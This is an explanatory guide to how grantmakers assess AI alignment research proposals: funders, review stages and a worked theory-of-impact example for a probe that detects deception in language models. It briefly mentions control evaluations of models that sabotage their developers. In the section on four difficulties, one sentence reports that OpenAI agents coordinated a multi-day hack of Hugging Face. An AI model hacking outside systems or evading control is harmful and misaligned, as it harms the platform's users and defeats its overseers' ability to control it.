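# How Grantmakers Evaluate Alignment Research Proposals

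## Who funds alignment research and why proposals are hard to judge

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems, including systems more capable than today's, reliably act as their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers security, misuse and government policy. AI companies do some alignment research themselves, and much of the rest depends on grants from foundations, pooled funds and government bodies. Grantmakers are the people who investigate proposals and recommend or decide which ones to fund.

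The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, names two problems in *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Work on these problems varies widely, as three projects in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* show. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language that people can read. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome of training easier to predict. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems that designers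 can make remember or forget. Theoretical work like theirs is conceptual research, which produces a definition, argument, model or theorem rather than an experiment.

### What a grant decision consists of

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide that draws on interviews with grantmakers, divides the judgement into two questions, which are how much good the project would do if carried out well and how well this team would carry it out. (80,000 Hours gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field.) Applicants supply most of the information and have reason to make their plans look good, so grantmakers also ask the applicants' former colleagues and neutral experts. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers seldom calculate the expected benefit of a whole project. They mostly rely on rules of thumb, intuition, talks with colleagues and the outcomes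 of similar grants, and save calculation for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference.

A grantmaker who likes a proposal still has to decide the terms of the grant. The funder can pay for all of a group's work or only one part, promise more money if the group reaches certain milestones, or back the same team for a different project. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the new alignment organisation Resolution describes a conditional grant with a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. After making a grant, the grantmaker may speak with the grantee as often as every other week or as rarely as once a year.

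Some funders practise active grantmaking, which means seeking out or shaping projects rather than judging the applications that arrive. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from a training programme for alignment researchers, lists both kinds of work for junior grantmakers, who process inbound proposals but also pitch researchers on neglected problems or help to found organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives, falls somewhere between the two kinds of work.

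### The main funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (The Next Web, 2026), is a foundation whose own staff investigate and approve grants. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest whose figures are often best guesses from public information, groups the grants differently and counts about $400 million across 226 grants in 2025, an average of about $1.8 million each. Alignment research accounts for only part of either total. The foundation's technical AI safety team made a little over $150 million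 in grants in 2025, according to the MATS notice.

Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, also has its staff choose grants, but it gives much less and funds mainly academics. It made 27 grants totalling about $10 million in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. It ran two relevant calls in 2026, both of which closed in May. The directory *Funding* (2026) lists grants of up to $5 million for the science of trustworthy AI, and $300,000 to $1 million for work on detecting deceptive behaviour in language models.

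The main government programme is UK AISI's Alignment Project, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The money comes from a coalition that includes public bodies in Canada and Australia, Schmidt Sciences, and AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. When UK AISI announced the first awards, it promised another round for summer 2026. But according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grant programmes.

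Other funders rely on part-time evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its evaluators, called Recommenders, use the S-Process, in which each states how they value funding each project and an algorithm turns their answers into shared grant recommendations. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that the year's round had twelve Recommenders and an expected total of $34.92 million across 89 grants, an average of a little under $400,000 each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) estimated $20–40 million for 2026, including $2–4 million for each of three separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

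Lightcone Commons opens the S-Process to many funders at once. Oliver Habryka, who worked on the SFF software, launched it in 2026. In *Lightcone Commons*, he expected participants to give out $15–25 million in a first round due to end in late October, with another round every three months. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct on their advice. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, which focuses almost exclusively on AI, planned to put about $2 million into the first round, as did the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years the usual source of small grants to individuals.

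LTFF has closed after making more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total and roughly $42,000 on average. EA Funds, its host organisation, has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has about $1 million in seed money. Like LTFF, the new fund pools donations, but a full-time team runs it. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and says grants rarely exceed $300,000.

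Regranting means giving chosen individuals a budget to make grants using their own judgement. Manifund is the best-known platform for it in this field. The bulletin counts 234 grants there in 2025, worth about $6 million in total, an average of roughly $26,000. Manifund also handled payments for the first round of grantmaking.ai, a site where applicants keep a public profile and reviewers can publish their opinions (*We're building grantmaking.ai*). That round offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, with three named reviewers, according to Manifund (2026).

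The list is incomplete. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and the bulletin's rough estimate for the OpenAI Foundation in 2026 is $250 million. Some sums also appear twice because funders give through one another.

Each type of funder has strengths and weaknesses. Staff at a foundation can follow a subfield for years and discuss a plan with an applicant, but they judge every proposal by one institution's view of the problem, and at Coefficient Giving a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. SFF changes its Recommenders from round to round, so a rejected project will probably have different judges next time. Those judges have less time than foundation staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served in four SFF rounds, mentions an official allowance of 30 hours in *Introducing Lightcone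 Commons* (2026). A government call can reach people outside the usual circles (the Alignment Project drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries), but applicants cannot count on another round. A regrantor can act within days but has no colleague to catch a mistake.

The amounts are also very unequal. Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026 is at least 25 times SFF's, so a team that needs tens of millions of dollars has few alternatives if Coefficient declines. The totals are not secure either. Manifund founder Austin Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI, and in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) he asks how a crash in AI companies' valuations would affect the field's funding. For now, staff time is in shorter supply than money.

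### Four difficulties

Much alignment research concerns AI systems that nobody has built. UK AISI considers today's methods for training and controlling AI "likely insufficient" for future systems. Researchers can test a new method on a current model, but the result matters most if it carries over to a more capable one, and reviewers have only arguments for judging whether it will. Researchers who study how AI agents evade control can now draw on real incidents. In 2026, for example, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an independent investigation followed. Researchers still have no comparable evidence about systems far beyond human ability.

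There is also no agreed measure of success. 80,000 Hours reports that, across all its causes, Coefficient Giving wants a dollar of grants to do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving that dollar to someone with an income of $50,000 a year. A grantmaker can attempt that calculation for a malaria programme, but for a theorem about supervising AI systems, almost every number would be a guess. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project, concedes that the goals of alignment are simple to state but that making them concrete will take a lot of research. Among his fellow advisers, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln want provable guarantees, while Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research non-profit Redwood Research, counts finding out how severe the risks are among the aims of research. Even a failure to make progress can count as a result, since Resolution intends either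 to speed up work on alignment or to find "evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". That is a fair aim for science, but it leaves a funder with few outcomes that would clearly show the grant was a mistake.

Alignment grants take a long time to show results, if they show any. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were organising as a side project. It grew into MATS, which Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) cites as one of many important grantees that did not look important at the start. Coefficient Giving chose this example itself, so it is weak evidence of how many similar grants came to nothing, and MATS trains researchers, so its growth is not a research result. But it does show that a verdict after one or two years would have been of little use. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to return little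 and a few to make up for all the others. If so, a grantmaker needs a long record before anyone can tell skill from luck. Coefficient Giving also thinks that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive within a few years, so a grantmaker who shares that view has to consider whether slow research would be ready in time.

Finally, most people who are qualified to review a proposal know the applicants. Jake Mendel, who makes technical grants at Coefficient Giving, used to be a researcher at Apollo Research, a non-profit in the same field. The Recommenders in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) include Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on alignment. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, reviewed applications for grantmaking.ai.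 Bengio advises the Alignment Project, and LawZero is among its grantees, though UK AISI describes its advisers' task as guiding the fund's direction and research focus, which is different from scoring proposals. None of this proves favouritism, and a funder that excluded everyone with a connection would lose most of the people able to spot a weak plan.

### The steps a proposal passes through

The Alignment Project's first round followed a common sequence of review stages. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) set a deadline of September 10, 2025 for expressions of interest (EOIs), short applications that decide who may apply in full. UK AISI received more than 800 EOIs, assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and invited 101 full applications. The guidance gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to improve their plans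 with a research sponsor. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

With the steps that other funders add, the whole path looks like this:

1. The funder publishes a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that says what work it wants and how to apply, or keeps a general application form open.
2. Someone screens the first applications and turns most or some of them away.
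3. The applicant gives a theory of impact, an account of the steps by which the research would reduce risk. Many funders say "theory of change".
4. Experts review the research plan. Conceptual proposals need different questions here, because they promise no experiment.
5. The grantmaker checks the team and the budget, and asks whether the work could do harm.
6. The grantmaker estimates counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. Two effects complicate the estimate. Funging is one funder's money displacing another's, so that the grant in effect pays for whatever the second funder does instead. Leverage is a grant causing others to give money they would otherwise have spent on something less valuable or not given.
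7. The evaluators combine their judgements and compare the proposal with the funding bar, the lowest expected value or score at which the funder still makes a grant.
8. After the grant, the funder can compare its forecasts with the results. This tests calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur.

Some proposals skip steps. In active grantmaking, the funder may choose an idea and then look for a team. A regrantor may handle everything alone, from the first conversation to payment. On Lightcone Commons, a grantor with a personal budget can fund a project immediately, and if the project wins money in the next round, that money first refills the grantor's budget.

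## Writing the call and screening first applications

A call for proposals affects which projects a funder can choose from, because researchers use it to decide whether to apply and what to propose. Two calls from 2025 were nearly opposite in approach. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published a detailed list of topics and asked for a very short first application. UK AISI's Alignment Project described its subject in two broad questions, asked for a longer first application, and told researchers which criteria it would use.

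### Coefficient Giving's list of topics

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas and starred its eight favourites, such as control evaluations, which test whether an AI system that was trying to sabotage its developers would get past their safeguards. It used a dagger to mark three areas with a high bar: language models designed to be easier to interpret, conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and, if possible, choose a starred one. It was willing to fund some work outside the list but gave the listed areas priority.

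Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a separate guide, describes what a proposal in each area had to include, what the foundation preferred, and which projects might fit. For example, a proposal for a control evaluation needed realistic tasks in which a malicious model could do harm, a team to build the safeguards, and a team to design attacks on them (the same people could do both). Anyone proposing to remove dangerous knowledge from a model had to test whether an adversary with full access to the model's parameters could recover it. Such specific requirements let researchers rule out many unsuitable ideas themselves, and the examples give newcomers a starting point.

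To write sections like these, staff usually review the literature at length and collect opinions from many outside people, according to MATS. Jake Mendel reports in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, partly by writing such calls. A colleague commented that Mendel's contributions to the sections on theory and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) brought in better proposals than the colleague's own attempt would have. This is weak evidence, because the post was a recruitment pitch and the colleague was guessing what proposals a different version would have attracted. Relying on specialists can also leave out topics that nobody on the staff knows well. The foundation conceded that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity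 with".

The first application was a 300-word expression of interest (EOI). Open Philanthropy read EOIs as they arrived, aimed to answer within two weeks, and let people send as many as they liked. It also invited EOIs from people unsure whether they would accept a grant, since the call was partly an experiment to measure demand. Applicants who passed this step sent a research plan, a timeline, a budget and details of their organisation. The foundation thought this information and a short video call would probably be enough for small grants. Larger grants needed more discussion, and the foundation hoped to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. It expected most grants to fall between $50,000 and $5 million.

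The foundation asked some applicants to revise and resubmit, and it kept the form open for three months after the April deadline so that they could.

### The Alignment Project's form and criteria

UK AISI allowed up to 1,200 words at the same stage: 500 on the problem and the proposed solution, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed their collaborators and their five most relevant research outputs, and chose the research priority closest to their proposal. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), its official answers for applicants, explains who could lead a project. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant. This prevented most PhD students from leading a project, but they could join as collaborators. Independent researchers could apply, and UK AISI would usually pair them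 with an organisation to manage the money.

UK AISI published five criteria for judging EOIs:

| Criterion | What applicants had to show |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem within the programme's aims, and how the research would advance its priorities, fill a gap in knowledge or help policymakers and practitioners |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes, a plan that fits the time and budget, and some thought about what could go wrong |
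| Innovation | An original approach that goes beyond small improvements to existing work, with collaboration across fields where it helps |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs, a way for the findings to reach people who can use them, and attention to what industry or regulators need |
| Team and resources | Relevant expertise and a track record, clear roles, and a reasonable budget |

Reviewers had to judge all this from little text. The form had no separate field for methods or routes to impact, so most applicants would have had to fit the problem, its importance, the method and its novelty into the same 500 words. Innovation and feasibility also tend to conflict, because an original method usually has less evidence behind it than a familiar one.

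According to UK AISI, a proposal had to pass all five criteria to win funding, which is a stricter rule than it looks. If a good proposal has a 90% chance of passing each criterion, and reviewers' mistakes on different criteria are unrelated, it will pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). The real figure would probably be higher, because a reviewer who likes a proposal may mark it generously on every criterion. UK AISI also softened the rule at a webinar. When asked which criterion mattered most, it said that reviewers would judge EOIs as a whole, and that sound, novel proposals with clear relevance, feasibility and practical impact had the best chance. UK AISI stated no preference between theoretical and empirical work, or between quick and long-term results.

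### From expression of interest to award

At stage 1, staff first checked each applicant's eligibility, legal registration and finances. The Research Sponsors, experts who would later work with the shortlisted applicants, then judged the eligible EOIs against the five criteria.

At stage 2, UK AISI gave each shortlisted applicant a sponsor who knew the subject. The sponsor could suggest a narrower scope, question the methods, point out risks, help fit the budget to the research and check the application before submission. UK AISI reports that applicants used this period to improve their theory of change, their plan for carrying out the work and their budget. This coaching helps people who know their own field but have never written an alignment proposal. It also makes it harder for the panel to judge how well a team plans without help.

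Sponsors could not sit on the panel that assessed the full applications, because UK AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias", the risk that someone who had spent weeks improving a proposal would argue for it. The panel made recommendations and a Selection Board made the final decision, though each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria. If a project won a grant, its sponsor followed its progress, typically through monthly calls.

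This separation applied only to the later decision. The sponsors had screened the EOIs themselves, with conflict-of-interest checks but no independent panel, and nearly all the rejections happened at that stage.

### How much the short form decided

UK AISI received more than 800 expressions of interest, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, an overall success rate of roughly 7.5%. About one applicant in eight reached the full application, and about three in five of those won a grant. Around 700 of the 740 or so rejections came at this first stage, although UK AISI's figures do not show how many of the 700 were ineligible rather than weak.

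A funder with this design should shortlist doubtful proposals for as long as it has enough sponsors to support them, because nobody looks again at a strong proposal that sponsors turn away. If sponsors shortlist a weak one, the panel can still reject it, and the applicant and the sponsor lose a few weeks of work.

The published numbers cannot show how many strong proposals UK AISI lost. If 100 of the 800 EOIs described projects that the panel would have funded after a full application, and the sponsors recognised 60 of them, UK AISI would have shortlisted 101, funded 60 and lost 40 good projects. It would also have shortlisted 101 and funded 60 if only 60 projects were good enough and the sponsors found every one.

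A funder could tell these cases apart by sending some rejected EOIs, chosen at random, to the full stage without telling the panel which ones they were. If UK AISI had added 70 of its 700, the panel would have wanted to fund about four in the first case and none in the second. The test would have required 70 more full applications, each with a sponsor. An easier check is to have two people screen the same EOIs separately and count how often they disagree, though both can make the same mistake. UK AISI's announcement of the awards mentions neither check.

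The number of grants depended on money as well as quality. The Alignment Project began with £15 million and eventually awarded £27 million to 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. At that average, the original £15 million would have funded about 33 projects, so some of the 60 may have won funding only because more donors joined.

Speed may have added to the errors, since the timetable allowed one week between the EOI deadline and the first-stage results. If every applicant used the full word limit, the sponsors had almost a million words to read, though applications had been open since the end of July and some may have arrived early.

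Rejected applicants got no individual feedback, so those who apply to other funders have no reviewers' comments to work from. UK AISI told them they could revise their proposals and apply again in a later round, which would have given it a second chance to find work it had missed. But it has since said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Some of the team that ran the Alignment Project have moved on to found Resolution, according to the new organisation's announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*.

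### Narrow and open calls

A narrow call suits a funder that knows what it wants and has staff who can judge it. Reviewers compare similar proposals, and applicants waste less time on ideas the funder would never support. But the funder has to be right about the topics, and its list can go out of date quickly. Open Philanthropy, for example, expected its priorities to change.

An open call can bring in work that nobody at the funder would have thought to request. The Alignment Project's grants went to mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, among others, and a list based on what the reviewers already knew would probably have missed some of them. But the reviewers had to compare proposals as different as an economic model of incentives and a new training algorithm.

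Most calls fall between these extremes. UK AISI preferred proposals that matched its research priorities but accepted other topics relevant to AI safety. Open Philanthropy listed many areas and used stars and daggers to show which ones it liked. This risked leading applicants to redescribe their work to fit a starred area. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). The credits are for safety research on models whose parameters anyone can download. The company suggests several directions but calls the list "non-exhaustive on purpose". Because each grant is small, a poor choice costs the company much less than it would cost a funder giving $5 million.

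### Published criteria and personal judgement

Government funders have to be able to explain how they spend public money, which favours published criteria and formal panels. The US National Science Foundation judges proposals in every field on intellectual merit (their potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (their potential to benefit society). It used the same two criteria for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, its 2023 programme on AI safety. Because these criteria are general enough for any science, applicants have to rely on the programme's own text to learn which advances would make AI safer. UK AISI made relevance to its priorities a separate criterion.

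Much of the Alignment Project's procedure came from UK AISI's earlier schemes. The first, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded research on risks to infrastructure and society and was run with a UK research council and the innovation agency Innovate UK. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported an initial £4 million for about 20 projects. The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. UK AISI's *Grants* shows that this fund already had the two-stage application and the Research Sponsors. It was also meant for research that would not happen without the grant, a condition missing from the Alignment Project's five criteria.

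When grantmakers publish their criteria, applicants know what to write about, which makes the process fairer to people who don't know the reviewers. But applicants also learn which phrases to use. Almost anyone can promise "tangible outputs" in a short form, so reviewers have to work out who means it.

Private funders have more freedom. Open Philanthropy set requirements for each topic, but its staff could ask an applicant whatever they liked during the investigation. Their questions can change the project. Mendel recalls that Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel made a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who later founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. A panel scoring the original form could only have approved or refused the $10,000. However, Mendel chose the example to attract job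 applicants, and Theorem's success with investors does not show that it has made AI safer.

A funder can also rely on one person's judgement and still make the reasoning public. One researcher alone manages the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction from the people in charge of them. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, the manager describes a round of $50,000 to $150,000 and the conditions for a grant, including a plan to benefit the public broadly. This explains the decisions to applicants, but it doesn't add a second reviewer who could catch the manager's mistakes.

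### How much to ask for at the start

Longer forms give reviewers more evidence but take applicants more time, and most applicants are rejected. If each Alignment Project EOI took one working day, applicants spent more than 800 days on them, about 700 of them on proposals that got no further. Writing Open Philanthropy's 300 words would have taken far less time. Astralis Foundation estimates that anyone with an existing idea can finish the first form in under an hour for *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, its 2026 call for policy work with a budget of about $10 million.

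A short form can also favour people with a reputation, even in a call that welcomes newcomers. An applicant can state an idea in 300 words but can hardly defend it, so the reviewer may rely more on the names of the applicant and the institution. UK AISI allowed 1,200 words, which leaves more room for an argument, but it also wanted previous research outputs and told career changers that they were less likely to be approved without evidence of successful work in the field.

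The right length for a first application depends on whether the applicant can revise it after a doubtful first reading. Open Philanthropy could ask for a revision, so a vague expression of interest was not necessarily rejected. At UK AISI, the first reading was final for everyone it did not shortlist, which is a good reason to ask for more information in the first application.

### Nominations and headhunting

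Some funders don't accept open applications. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that also makes grants, considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. FAR.AI explains in *Grantmaking* that it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals, and says it plans to hold public calls. The money comes from a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy. All four grants it lists went to university researchers, including Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich, who is studying several ways AI systems fail under attack.

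When a funder relies on nominations, the nominators do the first screening. They may know a researcher's abilities far better than a stranger could judge them from an EOI, and the funder avoids reading hundreds of weak applications. But people whom no nominator knows are never recorded, so the funder cannot count how many it excluded. FAR.AI lists its grantees' projects but not their results, so it is unclear whether its nominators chose better than an open call would have.

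Coefficient Giving now finds most of its grants through its own research instead of waiting for applications, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by one of its staff, explains that the foundation had received no good applications for many of the projects it considered most important. Its AI teams therefore began to identify missing organisations and look for people to found them. This takes far more staff time per dollar than an open call, and Coefficient closed one of its RFPs to free up time for it.

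Headhunting can be quick when the funder already knows what it wants. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so the foundation had little need for an application form to establish his ability. For a capable researcher without such a reputation, an open call may be the only way to get a grantmaker's attention.

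## Asking for and testing a theory of impact

Grantmakers need a reason to think that a project's results would make AI safer, whether the project comes from an open call or from headhunting. They usually ask applicants to supply that reason as a theory of impact.

### What funders ask

Some funders ask for only a few sentences on the theory of impact. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, since replaced, gave charities one to three sentences to describe their "plan for improving humanity's long term prospects for survival and flourishing" and explain how the money fitted into it. SFF also encouraged applicants to give percentages for how likely they were to spend the money as planned, but not for how likely the work was to reduce risk.

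*Grant applications and grand narratives*, an essay by someone who had applied to LTFF, Lightspeed Grants and SFF, reports that the first two used identical wording in their questions. Both asked what impact the project would have "on the world", how the applicant would know whether it had achieved its goal, and what the "path to impact" was. The second question is especially useful because the answer gives the funder something to check after the grant.

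For Coefficient Giving's AI governance RFP, which closed in January 2026, staff looked for a believable way to make a catastrophe caused by transformative AI less likely or less severe. They then asked whether that strategy justified the proposed activities. For example, independent testing of AI models might well reduce risk, but that would not justify paying for a conference about testing if the people who set the rules won't attend. For research projects, the foundation usually wanted applicants to have a specific audience in mind. It also suggested asking whether any of the most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. Applicants had to identify the main ways their project could fail and prioritize among the risks instead of listing every one. The RFP covered some technical work, such as evaluations of AI models, and an evaluator could ask the same questions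 about an alignment project.

Funders differ in how much they insist on a clear theory of impact. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says the fund prefers a concrete account but will support a project with a vaguer one if it seems good enough. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* lists theory of impact among the essential facts for donors, but offers to judge exploratory work and career changes by what the applicant has already done. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks how important the results would be if the project succeeded, and treats the chance of success as a separate criterion, which makes reviewers less likely to mark a project down twice for the same doubt.

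None of these funders explicitly asks applicants to state their assumptions. A questionnaire for researchers in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) comes closer. Researchers name the hazards or failures that their work affects directly, describe any indirect effects separately, and then imagine a future in which the work prevents a sudden, large loss of life. For example, a researcher who imagines a company catching its model in a lie assumes that the company was checking for lies, that the lie left evidence, and that managers acted on what they found.

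Applicants may have little room to explain their theory of impact. When Coefficient Giving published a request for proposals on global health in 2026, one reader asked how much of the theory of change had to fit into 2,000 characters, or about 300 words, and how much could wait.

### Testing the answer on an invented proposal

Suppose a university team asks for $400,000 to develop a method for detecting deception in language models. The team would train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the model outputs a statement it represents as false. In its application, the team promises that this will "help companies deploy AI safely".

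The evaluator first rewrites that promise as steps, each of which could fail even if the earlier ones succeeded. The probabilities here are invented.

| Step | Estimated chance | What people would observe if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The probe detects deception in today's models | 0.5 | It misses kinds of lies that were absent from its training examples |
| 2. It also works on more capable models | 0.4 | Its accuracy falls as the team moves to larger models |
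| 3. A developer adopts it | 0.3 | Company researchers read the paper but never run a trial |
| 4. A warning leads to a decision that prevents serious harm | 0.2 | Managers ignore the warning, or another safeguard has already caught the problem |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012, or about a 1 in 83 chance that the project prevents serious harm in the way the team describes.

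Next, the evaluator asks who would use the probe. "Companies" is too vague, because different people in a company need different tools. The staff who decide whether to release a model could run a slow, compute-heavy test once. Engineers who monitor the model after release need a test that uses little enough compute to run on every conversation and raises few false alarms.

That difference can determine whether a developer could adopt the method. Suppose a system handles 10 million conversations a day and deceives the user in 100 of them. If the probe catches 90% of the deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it will produce about 90 correct warnings and 100,000 false ones. No monitoring team could investigate them all, though the same probe might help in a test before release, where staff examine a few hundred conversations. Running the probe also requires access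 to the model's internal activity, so an outside tester who can only send the model questions couldn't use it.

The last column of the table shows which steps the funder could learn about from the grant. The team could test step 2 during the grant by developing the probe on small models, then trying it on larger models set aside for the test. Step 4 is much harder to check, because when no disaster happens, people may not know whether to credit the warning, another safeguard or luck. An evaluator has to rely on argument for step 4, and should expect to know little more about it after the grant than before.

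Applicants can do little about step 4, which has the lowest probability, but they have more influence over step 3. If a developer's agreement to run a trial raised the chance of adoption from 0.3 to 0.6, the result would double to 0.024, whereas raising step 1 from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase it by a fifth. The evaluator should therefore spend more of the conversation on adoption than on the details of the probe. UK AISI's research sponsors gave shortlisted applicants similar help with their theories of change.

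The funder can also use the steps to decide when to pay. If a $100,000 pilot could settle step 1, the funder could hold back the other $300,000 and pay it only if the pilot succeeded. Since the pilot has a 50% chance of success, the expected cost would be $250,000 instead of $400,000. The drawback is a delay between the two payments, during which the team may lose people.

### Why the product can mislead

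Multiplying four separate estimates gives the right answer only if the steps are independent, and they rarely are. The correct calculation uses conditional probabilities:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Suppose the evaluator got 0.3 for step 3 by estimating how often developers adopt proposed detectors of any quality. The probability that steps 1 and 2 both succeed is 0.2. If developers adopt 70% of the detectors that pass both steps and 20% of the rest, the overall adoption rate is still 30% (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3). But the estimate for step 3 should be 0.7, because it should cover only detectors that pass the first two steps. This raises the final figure from 0.012 to 0.028.

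Dependence between steps can also lower the figure. The developers most willing to adopt a deception detector are probably the most careful ones, whose other safeguards might catch the problem anyway. If adoption by such a company cut step 4 from 0.2 to 0.1, the original product would fall to 0.006. Applicants who describe their plans in more detail can also end up with lower figures. Eight steps at 0.7 each give less than 0.06, while a similar project described in two steps at 0.7 gets 0.49.

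The product also leaves out any benefit that comes by another route. A grant can train people who go on to do other safety work. 80,000 Hours points out that many of the people governments hired for their new AI safety institutes had gained their experience in grant-funded fellowships or research programmes. A grant can also produce a negative result, which can save other teams from trying the same thing, or teach the funder something. The ARM Fund team was the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the approach, partly to find out whether it could work. The fund counts this among its better grants.

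These routes can matter more than the one in the application. If preventing the harm is worth 100 units, the probe's main route is worth 1.2. Suppose a student on the project has a 30% chance of later doing work worth 5 units, which adds 1.5. Step 1 or step 2 fails 80% of the time, and if a quarter of those failures lead to a published result that saves other teams effort worth 2 units, that adds another 0.4. The total is 3.1 units, more than half of which was missing from the original calculation.

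However, almost any competent project trains someone, so this benefit seldom helps a funder choose between two proposals. An applicant should get extra credit only for something specific, such as hiring newcomers to the field or committing in advance to publish the results even if the project fails. The routes to impact that a proposal leaves out can also be harmful, for example if a weak probe gives a company false confidence.

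Because the estimate can go wrong in so many ways, the figure 0.012 works poorly as a score, but it can help evaluators find where they disagree. If one evaluator gets 0.012 and a colleague gets 0.04, they can compare their estimates step by step. They may find that they differ only about adoption, which a call to someone at an AI company could help settle.

### The case against asking

Some critics think asking applicants for a theory of impact does damage, because those who cannot know the answer make one up. Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed 50 senior academics at one British and one Australian university for *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, a paper on impact statements in grant proposals, Times Higher Education reported. Interviewees described the statements as "charades" and "made up stories", especially in subjects such as theoretical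 physics, where practical uses are hard to foresee. The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research* quotes a UK professor on such claims: "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes."

The interviews covered only two universities, a small sample, and cannot show how often reviewers believed the exaggerations. If reviewers mostly ignored them, the statements wasted time without changing who won, but if reviewers believed them, money went to the applicants most willing to exaggerate.

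*Grant applications and grand narratives* describes the same pressure among people who apply for AI safety and related grants. The writer wanted to give nutrition tests to vegans in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and supplies much of AI safety's staff and money. The project was useful but narrow. It seemed "small and sad" next to a question about impact on the world, and the writer felt an urge to invent something bigger. In another application, for a literature review on stimulants, the writer began adding a plan for personalised drug trials that they didn't want to run, but removed it before submitting.

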